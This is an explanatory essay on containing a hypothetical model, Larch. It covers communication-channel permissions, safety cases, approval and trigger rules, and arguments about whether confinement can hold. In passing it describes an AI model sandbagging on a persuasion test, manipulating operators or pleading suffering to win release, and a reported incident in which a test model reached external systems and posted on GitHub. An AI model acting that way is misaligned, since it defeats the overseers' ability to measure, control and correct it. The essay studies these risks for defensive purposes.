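- **Level 3 (50 to 69):** about as persuasive as a trained expert.
- **Level 4 (70 or more):** more persuasive than the experts.

Tests on weaker versions of Larch suggest a score of 58. The team adds 4 points for growth before the next test and 6 for error, which gives 68 and puts Larch at level 3. A score of 60 would have put it at level 4. Each cell in the table gives the levels at which a group may use a channel.

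| Who | Two-way conversation | Narrow answers | Raw logs | Rounded metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| Transcript readers | Never | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Gatekeepers | Never | Never | Never | 1–4 |
| Outside evaluators | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Other staff | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1 | 1–3 |
| The public | 1 | 1–2 | Never | 1–3 |

At level 3, conversations have fixed topics and short messages, and the team resets Larch's memory after each conversation. At level 4, people write every narrow-answer question in advance. An automatic monitor reads every record at every level. Gatekeepers see the transcript readers' forms instead of the raw logs.

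At level 3, a staff chemist who wants Larch's opinion on a solvent can't chat with it, but she can list five solvents and have an operator ask Larch to pick one. If she needs an explanation, she has to persuade an operator to include the question in a session. She may find this irritating, particularly if last year's model explained its answers.

Operators lose access to the raw logs at level 3 because they already talk to Larch, and the team wants the transcript readers to judge the same material independently. Evaluators can still talk to Larch and read the logs because they have to reach their own conclusions, but they should divide the work so that no individual evaluator does both.

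The levels in the table are based on persuasion ability because all four channels lead to people. The team needs a separate table for network connections and files, based on hacking ability. Larch might be at level 3 in one table and level 1 in the other.

The team considers how far it trusts Larch when it reviews the policy. If it has strong new evidence that Larch's goals are good, it can give Larch the permissions of one level lower, and go down another level at a later review. Many of today's frontier models would start at level 4, since leading models are already more persuasive than champion debaters. With monthly reviews, such a model could reach the public after three months at the earliest. If the team finds evidence of bad goals, it reverses these steps, even if the persuasion score hasn't changed.

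### Written reasons before work continues

A policy table shows what the team decided but not why, so a reviewer also needs the argument behind it. Other industries put such an argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment, such as which staff may use a model.

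Suppose the team wants to let three operators chat with Larch about polymer chemistry for two weeks. The team's safety case might rest on three claims, each with evidence. The operators can't alter the container, because every attempt to change its settings from their accounts failed. The monitor detects when a conversation goes off topic, because it caught 97 of 100 off-topic messages the team planted. Nobody will act on Larch's advice without a separate check, because the laboratory manager has to sign for every experiment. The case should also state what would overturn it, such as further training or an operator's transfer to the network team.

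OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) applies this idea to training. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It considers full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that AI cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

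The guidelines concern training runs, but much of their procedure would suit a communication policy. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, described the main requirements:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
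- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.
- Auditors get enough access to check the case, and a plan stands ready to pause all affected training if a new problem may invalidate it.

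OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them. The dissent report seems especially useful, because people who write a safety case usually know which conclusion they want. In the Larch example, a dissenter would ask what the three missed messages had in common. If all three were appeals for sympathy, a 97% success rate would be a weak reason to let the conversations begin.

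The veto is a good safeguard against one enthusiastic executive, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent. They all work for the company and may all want the run to continue. None of the listed requirements would stop a reviewer from discussing the case with the model.

### Who approves a change

The people who approve a looser policy should not have talked with the system. A gatekeeper can review the safety case, the dissent report and the transcript readers' forms without doing so. If the gatekeeper has a question for the system, an operator can ask it and a transcript reader can summarise the answer.

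Companies already send their most serious decisions to senior bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compared these arrangements. In 2025, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. At Google DeepMind, governance councils reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

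A board can't meet every time an operator wants an extra session. Gatekeepers could approve changes that the policy table already allows, such as moving Larch down a level at a scheduled review, and leave changes to the table itself to the board. Executives are harder to keep separate from the system. An executive who will decide on the new model's release may use it every day to draft letters and summarise reports, which gives the model many opportunities to influence the decision. The executive could use an older model until the decision is final.

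Reviewers also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's safety case programme. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms, and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side. But if they are right about their colleagues, that fear matters for every safety case the company writes, because people who are afraid to object will probably report small problems and leave out large ones.

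### What should trigger a change

Tightening restrictions should be much easier than loosening them. Any operator, reader or engineer should be able to close a channel at once and explain afterwards. If they were wrong, the team loses a day's work. Reopening the channel should require a gatekeeper's approval, even when the alarm turns out to be false.

An incident is the clearest reason to tighten restrictions. eWeek reported that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. This was sensible because the incident revealed a weakness in a kind of container that other models also ran in. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller-scale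 training and evaluation continued. A team can also restrict some activities and not others, for example by stopping conversations with Larch while continuing automatically marked tests.

Surprising test results should also trigger a review, even when they suggest the model is safer. Suppose Larch's persuasion score falls from 58 to 35 after a minor update. Larch may have become less persuasive, the test may have broken, or Larch may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The team should keep using the higher score until it knows why the score fell.

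New training can change both inputs to the policy. It may make a model more capable, and the evidence about the model's goals came from an earlier version. Large training runs therefore need tests along the way. OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for better training methods. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Schedules based on dates and on compute protect against different mistakes, so a team could review its policy every month or every time effective compute doubles, whichever comes first.

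Events unrelated to the model's training can also trigger a change in permissions. A new tool or a longer memory can make the same model more capable, and a newly discovered flaw in the container can make an existing permission unsafe. An operator promoted to a job with control over the network has to give up the operator role.

Too many triggers can defeat their purpose. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to produce false alarms. If a team runs 40 jobs a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it will get 146 false alarms a year. By the time a real incident occurs, the engineer on call may well have stopped reading the alerts. After OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model, it kept adjusting the new safeguards to reduce needless interruptions without weakening protection. The first version was deliberately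 conservative, which is a good way to start because the team learns which interruptions are needless before it removes any.

A team should loosen a restriction only after addressing the reason for it. If the team stopped conversations because Larch might manipulate its operators, a better firewall doesn't justify resuming them. The team should also change one thing at a time. If it admits ten new operators, lifts the limit on message length and stops resetting the memory in the same week, it won't know which change caused any trouble that follows.

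A series of small steps can add up to a large change that nobody approved. If five successive reviews each allow a change that raises the risk by 50%, the final risk is about 7.6 times the original. Anyone asking to loosen the policy should therefore state how far the new version departs from the original policy as well as from the current one.

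## What restriction costs and whether it can hold

People usually ask to loosen a communication policy because it gets in their way, and they are often right. Most channels a team closes would have carried useful work or evidence about the system, as well as risk. Some critics also doubt that any container could hold a very capable system. If they are right, the team would lose that work and evidence without containing the system.

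### What a team gives up

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) accepts that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but warns that this would severely reduce the system's usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. For example, a programmer whose software keeps crashing could use yes/no answers to learn that the fault is in the payment module, but she would have to write the correction herself.

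Restricting a system to yes/no answers makes it harder to study, because a wrong answer doesn't show why it was wrong. Suppose a contained system gets three of 20 questions wrong. It may have misread them, lacked the knowledge or lied. In a conversation, an operator could ask it to explain each answer, and even a dishonest explanation would give the team something to check. A strict policy can therefore outlast its purpose by making it slower to gather the evidence that would justify relaxing it.

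Babcock and colleagues expected competition to limit how much containment a team would accept. In a race, heavy containment would make its users fall behind, but responsible researchers might well accept measures that kept their costs within the same order of magnitude. Researchers might also use a container until it blocked something they needed, then break a security-critical part to get around it. The 2016 paper gives the example of developers who create unintended network connections while working around a technical fault. Such a connection can be worse than a weaker rule that everyone follows, because the rest of the team plans as if the connection did not exist.

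OpenAI's recent measures have been expensive but well within that range. In August 2026 it expanded its safety monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to SmarterX. eWeek expected the extra computing to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning probably set it back only slightly. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch index, less than the error in a typical score.

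OpenAI accepted these costs, so competition does not always prevent laboratories from being cautious. But it did so after its models had broken into another company's systems. A laboratory that has had no such incident may find it much harder to justify spending the 20%.

Withholding information about people creates a different problem, because a system can't learn human values without that information. A system might learn from a hospital's shift requests that one nurse always gives up her day off when a colleague is ill. It needs this information to plan a fair rota, but could also use it to get her to skip a safety check by telling her that a colleague is in trouble.

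Babcock and colleagues thought some subset of this information might be enough for developing value learning but too little for manipulation. They did not identify one, and they expected teams to need stronger protections of other kinds. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review article, also warns that systems with better models of people's minds could be better at deceiving them. The review distinguishes the ability to work out what people want from the motivation to provide it. The ability will probably improve as AI does, but the motivation may not, just as some people understand others' feelings well without caring about them. Good answers to questions about human values are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe to talk to.

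### The case for letting more people use the system

People find faults in a system by using it, and a small team can't use it enough to find the rare ones. Suppose a fault appears in one in 10,000 sessions. A team that runs 1,000 test sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million sessions of public use would produce it about 100 times.

The failures OpenAI's staff found in its long-running model support this argument. The persistence that helped the model solve difficult problems also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. It recommended combining tests with limited, monitored use and keeping the ability to pause or reverse a deployment.

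Records of past use can replace some of this contact. AI Brief (2026) summarised Deployment Simulation, an OpenAI method that used about 1.3 million de-identified past conversations to predict how models would behave after release. Its predictions of overall rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the method predicted a fault in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would put the true number at about 7 or 15. For coding agents, OpenAI simulated the results of the model's actions, so the test did not touch live systems.

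A contained model could be tested on old conversations without talking to anyone. But this method depends on records from wide use of earlier models, and the users in those records can't react to anything new the model writes. The test would probably reveal little about how well the model could persuade someone over a long exchange.

The case for learning from use depends on people being able to undo the errors they discover. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that many predicted scenarios allow no second chance, because an escaped system with bad goals or a dangerous bug could do immense damage. OpenAI could pause staff access to its long-running model but could not withdraw the idea that the model had already posted on GitHub. Wide use also reveals frequent, visible faults much better than it reveals a fault that a system deliberately hides.

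Developers may learn too little even from a fault that people notice in time. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, argued that learning from use can work if developers look for the underlying problem. If they keep patching symptoms, he wrote, they are "sitting on a time bomb". He was pleased that OpenAI had paused access to its model, but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news.

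The evidence supports wider contact when the developer can watch what happens and reverse it. For example, the Larch team could let its chemists use the model before its network engineers, since a chemist who is misled can repeat an experiment. Opening an untrusted model to a million people at once would be much harder to justify.

### Whether confinement must fail

Critics have long argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape no matter what its makers did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years, he argued, the prisoner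 could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

At that ratio, a jailer who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare the next. That would be an enormous advantage in a conversation, but it doesn't increase how much information the channel can carry. A prisoner who may only answer "yes" or "no" still sends one bit after two years of thought, although that bit can steer people who ask the wrong question. Vinge's argument is therefore a good reason to restrict free-form advice from a very fast system, but it is weaker against a container that never lets such advice out.

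David Chalmers remarked that a leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. He thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world almost certainly would, but he still favoured isolating early systems, which a laboratory has to test first.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) made the broader claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method. He noted that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and that he knew of no proof or rigorous argument that AI control is solvable. He regarded limits on a system's capabilities, including confinement, as temporary measures at best. He thought people could hope for safer AI but not completely safe AI, and that partial safety amounts to none when human survival is at stake.

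Yampolskiy deliberately analysed the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He agreed that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. Most systems that a laboratory tests fall between the two, and a proof about the worst case would not show where control fails. His view of partial safety also seems too strict, because a team that can reduce the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.01% has an excellent reason to do so.

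Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against calling a problem impossible too quickly. Such a claim covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one working method would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from the much weaker statement "I can't see any way to do that." Vinge's argument is closer to the weaker statement.

### A proof about programs that cause harm

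*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical proof that relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can answer this correctly for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

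The proof then turns a test for harm into a test for halting:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker, Harm(*R*, *D*). For any program *R* and input *D*, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), that first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
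3. Running *T* has no effect on the outside world, so the new program harms people if *T* stops, and only then.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* stops on *I*

5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

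For example, suppose *T* searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops only if it finds one. To judge the combined program, the harm checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical question open since 1742. The last line of the program is obviously harmful, but the difficulty is determining whether the search ever ends and lets that line run.

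Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a way to check for harm. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

A laboratory has one system and can choose a few channels for it, so it doesn't need to solve every case. It can restrict a container's output to "yes" or "no" without working out whether the program inside is harmful, and the limit holds whether or not the program ever stops. The control strategy in the proof also has to allow everything harmless, whereas a team may be willing to block a thousand harmless messages to stop one dangerous one.

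The proof also assumes that the program has a harmful action available, which a container is meant to prevent. The third step even depends on isolation, since it treats *T* as harmless because *T* cannot affect the outside world. A real container could still fail because its software has flaws or its operators act on bad answers, but those are practical problems whose difficulty the theorem does not address.

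People can sometimes settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No algorithm can identify them all. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Larger programs can be much harder, though, and a frontier model is vastly larger than these.

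Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledged that approximate methods might bring the error rate very close to zero, though never to zero. They noted that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but doubted that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Methods for proving software correct work only on very restricted programs and inputs. They argued that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need much more freedom. This trade-off between security and usefulness may be a bigger obstacle than the theorem.

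Alfonseca and colleagues also applied the theory to the capability estimate. Rice's theorem implies that no general test can decide every question about what programs do, and they inferred that people might not know when superintelligence had arrived. A team should therefore treat a low test score as evidence rather than proof of low capability, and keep the margin for error described earlier.

### Why a container that holds may not be enough

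Babcock and colleagues wanted containment for testing, not as a lasting solution. This makes containment easier because the container has to hold only for a limited time. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of failure is about 0.4% over a four-week test and about 41% over ten years.

Time limits don't help with other developers' systems. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He expected that laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

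Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18%. If one developer reduces its risk to zero, that chance falls only to about 17%. If all ten halve their risk, it falls to about 10%. A modest restriction that every developer adopts can therefore reduce the overall risk much more than a perfect restriction at a single developer.

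This is a good argument for making containment cheap and easy to copy. In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues urged developers of containers to publish their code, scripts and documentation so that others could easily use them. They also suggested starting early to influence technical standards, which take a long time to change. Common limits like those Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 could also reduce the competitive penalty, if rivals kept to them.

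A careful laboratory can also use containment to gain time. If it had the only highly capable oracle for six months, it could use it to work on safer designs or on defences against other systems. The world would be no better prepared for a less careful rival catching up if the laboratory spent those months using the oracle to pick shares.

### If the system's interests matter

Isolation might also harm the system itself, if it has interests that matter morally. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating such systems and creating systems that threaten humanity. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare, meaning that their lives could go well or badly for them, and that restricting their behaviour could harm them. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between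 AI safety and AI welfare?*, conclude that there is a moderately strong tension.

Any harm to the system from restricting its communication would depend on what it wants, if it wants anything. Solitary confinement hurts people because they need company, and nobody knows whether a language model has a similar need. Tight restrictions make this harder to find out, because a system that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't describe a harm that its operators didn't think to ask about.

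A gatekeeper can't take a plea for freedom at face value, because a system that wanted to escape would have reason to claim it was suffering whether or not it was. Blake Lemoine's reaction to LaMDA shows how strongly such claims can affect a person. A laboratory could send these claims to someone who studies AI welfare and has no control over the system's containment.

That person could recommend changes that open no new channel, such as dropping a test that seems cruel or saving a model instead of deleting it. Chalmers worried that switching off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide, and suggested slowing it down instead. Saving a copy takes fewer resources, and it would let people make amends later if they found they had wronged the system.
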